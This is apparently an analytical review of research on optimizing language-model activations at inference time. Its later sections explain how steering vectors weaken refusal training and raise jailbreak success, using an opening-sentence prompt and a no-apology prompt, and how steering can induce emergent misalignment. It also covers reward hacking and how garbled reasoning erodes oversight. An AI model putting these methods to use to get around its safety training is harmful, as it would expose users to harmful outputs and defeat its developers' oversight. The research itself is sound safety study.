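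They separated each activation's length from its direction. The concept score is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the steering vector, so it depends only on direction. Simple classifiers could detect the concepts almost as well from direction alone as from the whole activation, but hardly better than chance from length alone. Length therefore seems to carry little of the meaning, but it did affect perplexity. At a high concept score of 0.7, making the activations 20% longer than their original length reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while steering success changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

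Geometry helps explain why keeping an activation's length fixed can do harm. Suppose an activation starts with a concept score of 0 and the program raises it to 0.7 without changing the length. The rest of the activation, including what it encodes about the question, must then shrink to 71% of its original size. If the length may grow by 20%, the rest shrinks only to 86%. If the program adds the steering vector to reach the same score, the rest keeps its full size and the activation becomes 40% longer. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that strong steering at a fixed length leaves too little room for other information, though they don't test this directly.

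Two further comparisons show that a fixed length doesn't explain stability by itself. Restoring an activation's original length after adding a vector barely changed the results. At high strength, rotating every activation by the same angle raised perplexity far more than adding a vector and restoring the length, although both methods preserve length exactly. A loop that holds its latent vector to a fixed length could therefore still do a lot of damage.

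### Straight lines and curved paths

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, by Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues, comes closer to observing the manifold itself. They studied layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, near the end of the network, on four tasks in which the model had to count forward through weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet or people's ages.

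For each answer, Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the activations of the questions that share it, such as two days after Monday and three days after Sunday for Wednesday. They drew a smooth curve through the averages, which formed a loop for weekdays and months and an open curve for letters and ages. They did the same with the model's output probabilities. Distances along the two curves matched closely, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.999. Straight-line distances between activations matched less well, with a correlation of 0.36 for ages.

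They then moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve. On a circle with seven evenly spaced days, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is 78% of the way from the edge to the center, where ordinary questions about weekdays don't produce activations. Along the curve, the model's answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbors, and sometimes unrelated words became more probable than any single day.

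To measure how unnatural an output was, they took its distance from the nearest point q on the curve of natural outputs:

distance = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical. If one assigns two answers probabilities of 90% and 10% and the other assigns them 10% and 90%, it is 0.51. On average across the tasks, the total distance over the 50 steps was 2.8 times as large for straight lines.

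The ratio is large, but some of the distances behind it are small. For weekdays, the straight line's total was 0.93, or about 0.02 per step, so most of its outputs were probably close to natural ones, with the problems concentrated in the jumps. For ages, the average was 0.27 per step, which is substantial. The two methods also differed in how much of the activation they changed. Steering along the curve changed only the 64 components of the prompt's activation in which the researchers had fitted the curve. Straight-line steering replaced the whole activation with an average, which erased other information about the prompt. That loss, rather than the shape of the path, may account for part of the difference.

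*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which shares several authors with this work, reports a similar pattern in a model whose predictions follow a bell curve. When the experimenters tried to move the curve's center, steering in a straight line gave predictions far from any bell curve of the intended width, while steering along a fitted path kept them much closer.

### An optimizer that moved toward the manifold

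Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, which is more relevant to per-input optimization. They chose a natural sequence of outputs, such as a smooth shift from Thursday to Sunday, and used gradients to search for activations that would produce it, keeping the weights frozen. The search began on the straight line, away from the manifold, and its score had no term involving the manifold.

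The optimized paths were much closer to the activation curve than the straight lines. In the table, a match of 1 would mean a path lies exactly on the curve.

| Task | Output distance, straight line | Output distance, along the curve | Match, straight line | Match, optimized path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
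| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Here the gradient steps brought the activations closer to the manifold, because natural activations were a good way to produce natural outputs. This counts against the view that optimization must carry activations off the manifold.

However, the search could change only 32 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, the ones in which activations varied most on the task, so it could not stray in the others. On every task except weekdays, the researchers also penalized unusual lengths, to keep the search out of what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin". They evidently expected an unrestrained optimizer to find activations that produced the right outputs but were unlike those the model normally produces. The match scores also don't measure departures outside the few directions in which the curve extends.

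A second test used a small network that predicts the next frame of a video game in which a car must climb out of a valley. The search could change all 64 numbers in the activation. Straight lines were an average of 2.22 from the manifold, and optimized paths were an average of 0.29 from it. This result is less impressive than it looks because the "output" was a set of probabilities computed from the activation's distances to 128 points on the manifold. Matching a natural output therefore almost forces the activation back to the manifold.

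In the same test, however, when the researchers set a target that was not a natural output, the optimized activations left the manifold to reach it. Whether a loop stays in familiar territory therefore seems to depend on what its score rewards. The model could naturally write a correct solution to an algebra problem. But near-total confidence at every placeholder token, which LTPO's score favors, may not be a natural state on a hard question, and extremal Goodhart failures occur when a score is pushed to such values. A single score also constrains an optimizer far less than Wurgaft and colleagues' targets, which specified a whole probability distribution at each of 20 points.

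### Garbled reasoning and right answers

LatentSeek produces the most visibly odd output of these methods. Li and colleagues looked at the first three tokens that Llama-3.1-8B wrote on GSM8K and often found fragments such as "thecy" and "theella". One problem asks for the total downloads of a program that had 60 in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer in the third than in the second. The unaltered model answered 213. With LatentSeek, the model began its solution with "First solve the total downloads of downloads, the three months" and correctly answered 366.

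LatentSeek pushes each vector away from its previous token separately, without checking whether neighboring tokens fit together, so it is likely to produce broken phrases whatever the model's best way of reasoning may be. This is a simpler explanation than Li and colleagues' inference that the best reasoning paths for language models differ fundamentally from human ones. In the downloads problem, the calculation is readable, since the solution adds 60, 180 and 126.

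The garbling doesn't clearly support the off-distribution account either. LatentSeek's altered vectors reach the layers only as tokens, so a user could produce the same activations by pasting in the same broken opening. The activations are therefore natural by Mishra and colleagues' standard, even though the text is strange.

If the true objective is a correct answer, these examples are successes. They show that a model can recover from a bad opening, but not that bad openings are harmless. Li and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate the effect and don't compare accuracy on garbled and clean solutions. Accuracy also drops when LatentSeek alters longer stretches, which suggests there are limits to what a model can recover from.

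The loss of readability matters most when someone relies on the written reasoning to decide whether to trust a result. A few nonsense words do little harm in a school arithmetic problem with a known answer. But suppose an employee must approve a model's written plan before the model changes a company's database. If the opening is garbled, the employee can't tell what assumptions the model started from, even if the final step looks sensible. An employee who has seen garbled plans turn out well may also stop treating garbled text as a warning.

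### What counts as far from the manifold

The main objection to the off-distribution account is that there is no agreed way to measure how far an activation is from familiar ones, which makes it hard to test whether damage grows with distance.

The available measures conflict. By Mishra and colleagues' standard, nearly every altered activation is outside familiar territory, however small the change. Length is misleading in Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, where the activations that changed more in length worked better. Wurgaft and colleagues can measure distance from a fitted curve, but they first had to group the activations by correct answer, and for letters and ages they also had to supply the order. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that the method extends to abstract concepts such as refusal, and no one has fitted such a curve for "reasoning correctly about this problem". Xu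 and colleagues infer validity from the loss of capability, which is what distance is supposed to explain.

Another of Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments suggests that a statistical measure of distance can also mislead. Such a measure divides each movement by how much activations normally vary in that direction, so a move of 1 is unremarkable where they normally vary by 10 and extreme where they normally vary by 0.1. Aparin and Gaintseva took steered activations and turned them further, holding both length and concept score constant. Turning them toward random directions did the least damage, and turning them toward the directions of greatest natural variation did the most. By the statistical measure, the random moves should generally have gone further from familiar territory. The high-variation directions probably do more damage because they carry information that the later layers use, while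 most random directions carry little.

An activation can also resemble natural ones statistically but differ in ways that affect the network. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* reports that natural activations differ geometrically from synthetic ones with a similar distribution. A learned measure may do better. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* uses a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by removing noise, to move steered activations back toward the manifold while keeping their meaning. The size of that correction could serve as a measure of distance, but it would depend on which activations the diffusion model was trained on, and the model might also correct a rare but sound activation.

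Rare but sound activations do exist. In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned ordinary words such as "film" and "rain" to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of 2,048 words that traced a random walk on the grid. The positions had nothing to do with the words' meanings, so training can't have taught the model this arrangement. Its activations still came to mirror the grid, and distances along the activation surface correlated at 0.99 with distances between its outputs. The model therefore processed the activations in an orderly way, even though the input was bizarre and their structure was new.

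Unfamiliarity alone therefore can't count as a failure. If only harmful departures counted as leaving the manifold, no experiment could show the account to be wrong. To test the account, researchers need a measure of distance that they fix before they look at the answers. That measure would also have to distinguish a vector that optimization has pushed somewhere useless from one that is unusual because the user's question is unusual.

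## Experiments that tell the three explanations apart

An experiment can tell the three explanations apart by varying one thing at a time, such as the score, the direction of the activation change or its length.

| Change to the loop | If the score is gamed | If the failure is adversarial | If the failure is off-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better score, same distance | Failures mostly disappear | Failures persist | Failures persist |
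| Random directions, same distance | Little harm | Little harm | About as much harm |
| Much shorter moves along the computed direction | Less gaming, less harm | Harm persists | Harm disappears |
| Activation pulled back toward the manifold | Failures persist | Unclear | Failures mostly disappear |

Two of these tests change more than one thing at once. A better score has a different gradient, so changing the score also changes the direction of the move. Pulling an activation back toward the manifold also undoes part of the move, so the experimenter should compare the result with that of a shorter step.

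None of the papers on GradCuit, LatentSeek and LTPO runs this full set of tests, but two of them include controls with random directions to find out where the gains come from.

### Random directions in GradCuit

Yu and colleagues removed parts of GradCuit one at a time in tests with five models, three benchmarks and boxed answers. In one version, they replaced the computed direction of each update with a random one.

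| Version | Average accuracy over 15 settings |
|---|---|
| Plain chain-of-thought prompting | 60.5% |
| Fixed sentence added, no updates | 62.0% |
| Random updates to the sentence's activations | 64.2% |
| Gradient updates (full method) | 66.6% |

Random updates therefore account for almost half of the gain from updating over the fixed sentence alone. Averaged across three of the five models, the random version scored 60.6% and LatentSeek, which uses reward-guided updates, scored 60.3%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the middle layers are a good place to search, even without a computed direction.

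A simpler explanation is that random updates give the model's self-check different answers to choose from. GradCuit always picks the most probable token, so a second attempt with unchanged activations would produce the same answer word for word. A random update makes the next attempt different, and the loop still stops at the first answer that passes the self-check, so it effectively chooses among up to eleven answers. When the same self-check chose among five ordinary samples, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 61.7%, so selection could plausibly explain much of the 2.1 points that random updates added.

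The random steps were also much shorter than the gradient steps. Each random step had a total length of 0.001, spread over all the altered activations. Adam's first step instead moves every number by about 0.001. With 13 activations of 4,096 numbers each, its total length is

0.001 × √(13 × 4,096) ≈ 0.23

This is about 230 times the length of a random step, which moves a typical number by 0.000004. In the 16-bit format that GradCuit uses, rounding erases a change that small unless the number is below about 0.002. Most of the numbers probably didn't change in the first random step, yet the step still produced different answers.

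Because of this mismatch, part of the gradient version's 2.4-point advantage may come from longer steps rather than a better direction. The random version also changed the activations too little to show whether unfamiliar activations do harm.

### Noise and constant grades in LatentSeek

Li and colleagues ran a different control on GSM8K. They added random noise to LatentSeek's vectors once, instead of updating them, and let the model finish the answer. At all three noise levels they tried, average accuracy was below that of the unaltered models, by 1.2 to 1.5 points with boxed answers and by 0.3 to 0.7 points with JSON. They conclude that LatentSeek's gains come from gradient guidance, not random perturbation.

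Here the noise typically changed each number by 0.7 to 1, while LatentSeek's usual step is 0.03. The random moves were therefore about 24 to 33 times as long as an update, yet they lowered accuracy by only about one point. This is only mild evidence against the off-distribution account, because no transformer layer processes these vectors.

A gradient step can have more effect than much larger noise. Suppose only one other token has a logit close to the top token's, and let w be the difference between the two tokens' rows in the last matrix. The other token replaces the top one if the gap between their logits closes. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 typically changes the gap by the length of w, and it widens the gap as often as it narrows it. An Adam step of 0.03 narrows the gap by 0.03 times the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. If w has 4,096 entries that follow a bell curve,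 that sum is about 51 times w's length, so the step narrows the gap by about 1.5 times w's length. The direction of the step therefore matters a great deal for changing a token, although the new token may not be better.

The runs in which every answer got a grade of −1 scored 14.21 points below self-grading. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the grade guides the search. But a constant grade also removes the stopping rule, and with Adam the first update is almost the same in both versions for any answer that self-grading rejects. Most of the 14.21-point gap therefore probably comes from the stopping rule.

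### Why the two papers seem to disagree

Random changes helped GradCuit and did nothing for LatentSeek, but the two controls differed in almost every respect.

| | Random updates in GradCuit | Noise in LatentSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Halfway through the layers | After the last layer |
| Number of random moves | Up to ten | One |
| Stopping rule | First answer that passes the self-check | None |
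| Length compared with the first computed step | About 1/230 | About 24 to 33 times |

The stopping rule can raise accuracy even if random disturbance alone would not. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and randomly disturbing its activations once on every question would turn 4 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right, leaving accuracy at 60%. Now suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones, and the program disturbs the activations only for rejected answers. The judge rejects 12 right answers and 32 wrong ones. At the same rates of change, the model loses an average of 0.8 right answers and gains 3.2, so expected accuracy rises to 62.4% after one round.

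The layer probably matters too. A change halfway through the network can affect every later token directly, while LatentSeek's noise can only change the opening words. Two more runs would show how much each difference contributes. One would run GradCuit with a single random change and no self-check, and the other would run LatentSeek with fresh noise each time until its own grade passed the threshold.

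### What LTPO's update does

A short calculation shows how small a part of LTPO's update follows the gradient. Each update moves the placeholder vectors H by ηR(H + ε)ε/σ², where ε is the random noise and R the confidence score. If g is the gradient of the score, then for small noise R(H + ε) is approximately R(H) + g·ε, and the move becomes

η R(H) ε/σ² + η (g·ε) ε/σ²

The first term points along the noise, whatever the gradient is. Over many probes it averages to zero, while the second term averages to ηg, the uphill step. LTPO takes only one probe per update, so the first term doesn't average out.

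The random term has a typical length of ηR√D/σ, where D is the number of values in H. If a typical probe changes the score by s, the gradient has length s/σ, and the ratio of the uphill step to the random one is

s / (R √D)

With ten placeholders of 4,096 numbers each, √D is about 202. If R is 6 and s is 1, the ratio of the uphill part to the random part is 0.0008. Over repeated rounds, the uphill part adds up while the random part partly cancels. Even so, the two would become equal only after about 1.5 million rounds, and LTPO runs at most 20.

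The always-positive score makes this worse. Reinforcement learning programs often subtract an average score, so that a below-average probe pushes the vectors away from itself. In this example, subtracting it would cut the rounds needed to about 41,000, still far more than 20.

H also hardly moves. Ye and colleagues list a noise decay factor of 0.9 for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. If the decay applies every round and the score stays near 6, all the updates together move each number in H by about 0.1, while even the last probe shifts it by about 1.4. LTPO therefore comes close to best-of-n sampling with 20 samples, because all 20 probes are centered on almost the same point.

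Khalaf and colleagues call the point where more selection starts to reduce true quality the "hacking threshold". Their result on how many times the quality curve can change direction would apply fairly directly to LTPO, under the same conditions, if all its probes came from the same distribution. Because LTPO's noise shrinks, the result applies only approximately.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the benefit of optimization comes from the score's "directional signal" and not from its exact formula. Their evidence is that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ASDiv-Aug, a set of school word problems, stayed between 88.6% and 89.1% when they varied the number of top tokens in the score from 5 to 100. But in their main comparison, the same model scored 89.5% with unoptimized placeholders, so accuracy may have barely changed because the optimization had little effect on this benchmark.

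### How much of the pressure comes from gradients

Some of these methods rely less on gradients than their names suggest. In LTPO, most of the optimization pressure comes from keeping the best-scoring candidate. In GradCuit, random nudges with a self-check produce nearly half of the gain from updating.

Random search also works surprisingly well on weights. *Neural Thickets* (2026) tests RandOpt, which perturbs a trained model's weights at random and combines the answers of 50 altered models. With equal training computation, it often outperformed standard reinforcement learning methods that took hundreds of update steps. RandOpt had an advantage in that comparison because the reinforcement learning models answered only once. Part of its gain also came from better formatting. Still, useful variants of a model's computation may be common enough that a program can find them without a gradient.

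Gradient pressure and selection carry different safety risks. Selection can exploit a flawed score without any gradient, as in Wahi's examples, so the Goodhart account applies fully to LTPO. The adversarial account applies much less, because LTPO's random probes are so poorly aimed. SLOT, RE-Control and ∇-Reasoner follow the gradients of their scores, so a lack of adversarial harm in LTPO would be only weak evidence that they avoid it too.

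### A video model that failed in two ways

The clearest case of one failure following another comes from training a video generator. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) updated the weights of Wan2.1, a model with 1.3 billion weights, to raise its ratings from a fixed reward model. The reward model rated the generator's noisy internal representations instead of finished videos. This differs from per-input optimization because it changes the weights, but the score acts on internal representations in both cases.

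In one run, nothing kept the generator close to real videos. The reward reached about 0.95 within 20 updates. The videos blurred by step 15, showed grid-like patterns by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. This general damage fits the off-distribution explanation, but the speed and the grid patterns could also be signs of an adversarial failure.

In a second run, Su and colleagues added an anchor, a training term that keeps the generator able to reproduce real videos. The generated videos no longer collapsed, but they lost most of their motion.

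| Update step | Reward | Motion | Image quality | Consistency of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

This looks like a Goodhart failure. The reward rose as the videos became nearly static, and image quality fell only slightly. The consistency measure improved because a subject that doesn't move looks the same in every frame. The anchor worked somewhat like pulling activations back toward the manifold. It prevented the general collapse but didn't correct the score's bias toward still videos.

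Su and colleagues attribute both failures to the generator moving beyond the reward model's training data. This is compatible with the two-stage reading, since a scorer's errors on unfamiliar videos are an extremal form of Goodhart's law. They also compared reward models built on four different layers of the generator. Motion collapsed after 850 updates with the reward model whose ratings correlated best with image quality (0.54), and after 290 with the worst (0.37). The other two fell in between in the same order. Motion therefore collapsed later with more accurate reward models, as the Goodhart account predicts, but the layers may also differ in how easily gradients can exploit them.

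Retraining the reward model on the generator's latest videos wasn't enough to prevent collapse. When Su and colleagues did this without their anchors, motion first rose to between 84 and 90 and then fell below 20. Using retraining and anchors together avoided the collapse.

The exact numbers are uncertain. For the fixed reward at step 500, one table gives a motion score of 54.17 and another gives 67.06. The training curve for the anchored setup also shows no clear rise in reward over 2,500 updates, although the table above shows one. The results show the collapse without an anchor much more clearly than the size of the later decline.

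### Direction and distance in other experiments

Benchmark accuracy is a poor measure of failure because it combines the answers a method corrects with those it makes wrong. GradCuit also makes no further updates once its self-check accepts an answer, so most correct answers are never updated. Some research on fixed steering vectors and on small disturbances measures the effects of direction and distance more directly.

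Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, come closest to testing the adversarial account. They studied fixed steering vectors in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. For each vector, they computed how sharply the model's behavior curves as the vector changes in different directions, and the 15 directions with the most curvature are the "sharp" ones. The researchers then steered along the part of the vector that lies in those directions, at ten strengths, on 100 test prompts for each of four behaviors.

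In each of 36 conditions, steering along the sharp part produced the opposite of the intended behavior on 53% to 100% of prompts, averaged over the strengths. In one condition with Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 77%, compared with 0% for steering along the flattest directions. The lowest of the 36 rates are barely above the 50% expected by chance. As defined, the measure compares the probabilities of a wanted and an unwanted token, so it may count prompts where the model already preferred the unwanted one before steering.

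Azizi and colleagues' more persuasive result comes from removing the sharp part of the vector and keeping the rest. This shortened the vector by less than 3% and barely changed its direction, yet the model's written responses improved in all 25 conditions they tested. Distance can hardly explain an improvement from such a small change in length. They tested steering, but the result probably matters for gradient methods too. They trace the sharp directions mainly to the way later layers amplify small changes, and the same amplification shapes the gradient of any score computed from the output. A gradient step is therefore likely to have a large component in sharp directions.

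In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) turned activations at an early layer toward various directions, keeping each activation's length fixed, and measured the change near the end of the network. Small turns had little effect in any direction. For larger turns, the effect was up to about 70 times greater in the most sensitive directions than in the least sensitive. Directions with a recognizable meaning, such as gender or wealth, generally had more effect than random ones.

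Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested whether the network is specially tuned to meaningful directions by comparing them with mixtures of two. They found a modest effect. In their typical fit, getting the same response from an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions takes a push only about 5% larger than along either direction alone. They measured the size of the response but not whether it makes an answer worse.

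Two earlier experiments on GPT-2 show ways to measure how far a perturbation moves an activation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) increases the length of perturbations from 0 to 101 at a layer where two real activations are about 82 apart on average, so a perturbation's length can be expressed as a fraction of that average distance. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), the model's predictions changed sharply only after a perturbation had replaced more than 40% of the original activation.

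Larger changes along random directions also have little effect on behavior. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations in a plane to make a model more or less likely to refuse requests. When two random directions defined the plane, five of six models showed little or no steering effect.

For small changes to the activations, these results favor the adversarial explanation over the off-distribution one, because the direction of the change matters much more than its size. None of the experiments varies the quality of a proxy score, so they can't distinguish either explanation from the Goodhart one.

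### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would vary direction, distance and the quality of the score independently. It needs a smooth score, such as RE-Control's value function. GradCuit's verdict wouldn't work, because a rejected answer leads to the same update whether the judge was right or wrong. A better judge would change which answers the loop alters, but not the direction it moves them.

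The experimenters could train three value functions on the same graded answers, with none, 15% or 30% of the grades deliberately reversed. They would then take 500 questions that the model already answers correctly and move its activations in three kinds of direction:

- the direction computed for that question from one of the value functions
- the direction computed for a different question from the same value function
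- a random direction

The direction from a different question is a stricter control than the random one. Most random directions carry little information that the network uses, so they may look safe even when other moves of the same length would do damage. A direction from another question resembles a real update but was not computed for the question being answered. If it spoiled as many answers as the question's own gradient, the harm would come from moving in directions the network is generally sensitive to, not from tailoring the search to one input.

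Each move would have one of five lengths, from 0.1% to 100% of the typical distance between two natural activations at that layer. The model would write one answer after each move, with no early stopping and no choice among candidates. The main measure would be the share of right answers that became wrong. A second run could use a separately trained network to pull the moved activations back toward the manifold.

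The first run needs 35 combinations, because the random directions don't depend on the value function. That comes to 17,500 answers per model, or 35,000 with the second run. GradCuit's main comparison generated about 42,000 answers across its five models, so an ordinary research group could run this experiment.

With 500 questions, the experiment could detect fairly small differences. For example, if following the most accurate value function's gradient made 50 right answers wrong, and random moves of the same size made 25 wrong, the difference would probably not be due to chance. Repeating the test with a value function trained on reversed grades would then show how much of the damage depends on the score.

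## How safety training weakens without an attacker

The experiments so far mostly measure whether answers are correct, but changing a model's activations can also affect behavior that the proxy score doesn't measure, most importantly refusal. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or weapons, and they test for this before release. If a company later adds a loop to improve answers to mathematics questions, the loop may alter the activations that refusal depends on, even though nobody involved wants a less safe model.

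The evidence that safety training can weaken without an attacker comes from fixed steering vectors. Three studies from 2026 found that these vectors can make a model more likely to help with harmful requests. The studies show how easily a change in activations can disturb refusal, but none of them tests per-input optimization, so they don't show whether SLOT or GradCuit has this effect.

### Refusal depends heavily on one direction

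In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in activation space strongly influences whether a model refuses. Removing this direction from models' activations made them comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later papers argue that refusal depends on several directions, but that is still few compared with the thousands of dimensions in an activation.

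Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, describe a simple model of why this makes refusal fragile. Suppose the model refuses whenever the score w·h exceeds a threshold, where h is the activation and w is the refusal direction. Adding α times a steering vector v changes the score to

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

Suppose w has length 1, the threshold is 5, and a harmful request scores 8. A steering vector of length 20 at right angles to w leaves the score at 8. If the cosine between the vector and w is −0.2, the score falls to 4, below the threshold, and the model complies. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of the same length would typically change the score by only 0.3, but nothing in how developers build vectors for tone or format prevents a larger overlap with w. If refusal depended on hundreds of separate directions, a vector would rarely oppose most of them at once.

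### Steering toward compliance and toward JSON

Xiong and colleagues acted as developers who wanted a more useful model. They tested two kinds of vector on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-7B. The compliance vector was meant to stop a model from refusing harmless requests. They built it from 100 harmless instructions by comparing activations for refusals with activations for compliant replies. The JSON vector was meant to make a model answer in JSON. They built it from 400 requests with and without an instruction to use that format.

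Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector reduced Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% and Llama-3's from 2% to 0%. The JSON vector raised the share of outputs that were valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points.

The researchers then gave the models the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, without rewording them. With the compliance vector, Llama-3's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled, rose from 2% to 38.5%. A developer who tested only harmless requests would have seen two fewer refusals per hundred and missed this increase. With the JSON vector, Llama-2's attack success rate rose from 0% to 11.5%.

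Steering also helped jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training. One automated attack, which keeps rewriting a request until the model complies, succeeded 77% of the time against the unaltered Llama-2, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Two other attacks showed the same pattern, but they were tested on only 50 requests, so the JSON vector added two or three successes.

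The compliance vector is a poor test of accidental harm because it is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. Its results mainly show that it doesn't distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. According to the paper's appendix, Xiong and colleagues also chose its strength partly for a low refusal rate on 100 harmful questions, which a developer with only benign aims would have no reason to do.

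The JSON vector is a fairer test because its direction comes from formatting alone and a formula sets its strength. But the measured size of its effect depends on the judge. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests from another benchmark, SorryBench, according to a general-purpose rejection classifier and a judge trained for SorryBench.

| Model and judge | Unaltered | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
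|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, general classifier | 85% | 79% | 75% |
| Llama-2-7B, SorryBench judge | 90% | 83% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B, general classifier | 25% | 11% | 23% |
| Llama-3-8B, SorryBench judge | 86% | 30% | 83% |
| Gemma-7B, general classifier | 85% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemma-7B, SorryBench judge | 90% | 68% | 85% |

The unaltered Llama-3 has a refusal rate of 25% according to one judge and 86% according to the other, so at least one judge is unreliable for that model. According to the SorryBench judge, the JSON vector lowers the refusal rate by only 3 to 5 points. The 46 extra harmful answers from Llama-2 on HarmBench are too many to be due to chance, so steering for format probably weakens refusal, but much less than the compliance results suggest.

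### The first words of the answer

Xiong and colleagues explain the loss of refusals partly by how the answer begins. They draw on a 2024 hypothesis that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. Refusals usually start with words such as "Sorry", and a model that has begun to refuse tends to continue. A model that starts with "Sure" tends to go on to help.

A small shift at the start of a response can have a large effect. Suppose a model begins to comply in 2% of its responses to a harmful request. If steering raises the logit of the compliant opening by 3 relative to the refusal, the odds of compliance grow about twentyfold and the probability rises to 29%. This can happen even if steering changes nothing about how the model works after the opening.

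To look for such a shift, the researchers measured how much steering changed the predicted probabilities at each token of 125 harmful replies written by another model. The change was largest over the first few tokens and then settled down. This fits the hypothesis, but both vectors would produce the pattern even if the hypothesis were false, because the compliance vector came from contrasting openings and an answer in JSON has to begin differently from one in prose. The measurement also doesn't show that the change in predictions caused the harmful answers.

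Xiong and colleagues' other explanation is that steering narrows the margin between harmful and harmless requests. They drew a two-dimensional map of activations from a late layer of Llama-3, on which a line separated the two kinds of request fairly well. The compliance vector moved 60.8% of the harmful requests to the harmless side, and the JSON vector moved 58.2%. Such maps distort distances, and the researchers call theirs only illustrative. These nearly equal shares also don't match the refusal rates. According to the SorryBench judge, Llama-3 still refused 83% of harmful requests with the JSON vector but only 30% with the compliance vector.

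### Overlap with the refusal direction

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from LatentSeek's, measured the geometry more directly. The team used multiple-choice questions to build vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness, hallucination and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They added the vectors at several strengths, in both directions, to six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. The models then responded to 100 harmful requests, either as written or with one of two simple jailbreaks. One tells the model which sentence to start with, and the other forbids apologies and disclaimers.

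Some vectors raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 points, and others lowered it by as much as 50. Without a jailbreak, the changes were usually below 15 points. The effect often had little to do with the trait's meaning. Steering toward sycophancy generally made models less safe, as one might expect, but steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights made them refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

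The cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction predicted these effects well. For each model, the researchers fitted a line relating the cosine to the change in attack success per unit of steering strength. They also removed each vector's component along the refusal direction and repeated the tests. The table gives the results for the jailbreak that dictates the opening sentence, with changes in percentage points.

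| Model | Slope of the line | Variation explained | Average change in attack success | Same, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5 | 2% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | −36.5 | 87% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-7B | −82.1 | 87% | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −125.2 | 85% | 13.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −180.7 | 91% | 20.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −193.4 | 88% | 12.7 | 10.2 |

For Qwen2.5-14B, the slope means that a vector with a cosine of −0.1 to the refusal direction adds about 18 points more per unit of strength than a vector at right angles to it, or about 27 points more at the highest strength tested, 1.5. The smallest model showed no relationship with this jailbreak but a strong one with the other.

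Li, Fastowski and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. In the Qwen family, the slopes get steeper with size when jailbreaks are used, but stay between −20 and −29 for all four models without jailbreaks. The trend may therefore be due more to how larger models respond to these particular jailbreaks than to greater sensitivity to overlap.

Removing the overlap reduced the effect by only 11% to 25%, averaged over the three kinds of prompt for each model. If the overlap caused the whole effect, removing it should have eliminated the effect. The researchers suggest that refusal involves other directions too, or that later layers restore the removed part. Vectors opposed to refusal may also share some other property that weakens it, and a strong correlation across nine vectors per model can't rule this out. Still, removing the overlap probably changed most vectors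 very little. A vector with a cosine of −0.2 becomes only 2% shorter, so the reduction in effect suggests that the overlapping part has far more effect for its size than the rest.

### Misalignment from a fine-tuned model's activations

In 2025, researchers found that models fine-tuned (trained further on a small dataset) to write insecure code also began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, a result now called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a steering vector can have the same effect without changing the model's weights.

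The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, and averaged the difference between their activations. They then amplified this vector and added it to the original model's activations. As a control, they repeated the procedure with secure code. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a coherent, harmful answer on two benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. The original model gave no such answers.

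| Model | StrongREJECT | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 19.8% | 28.7% |
| Original, with vector from insecure code | 23.3% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | 9.9% | 15.0% |
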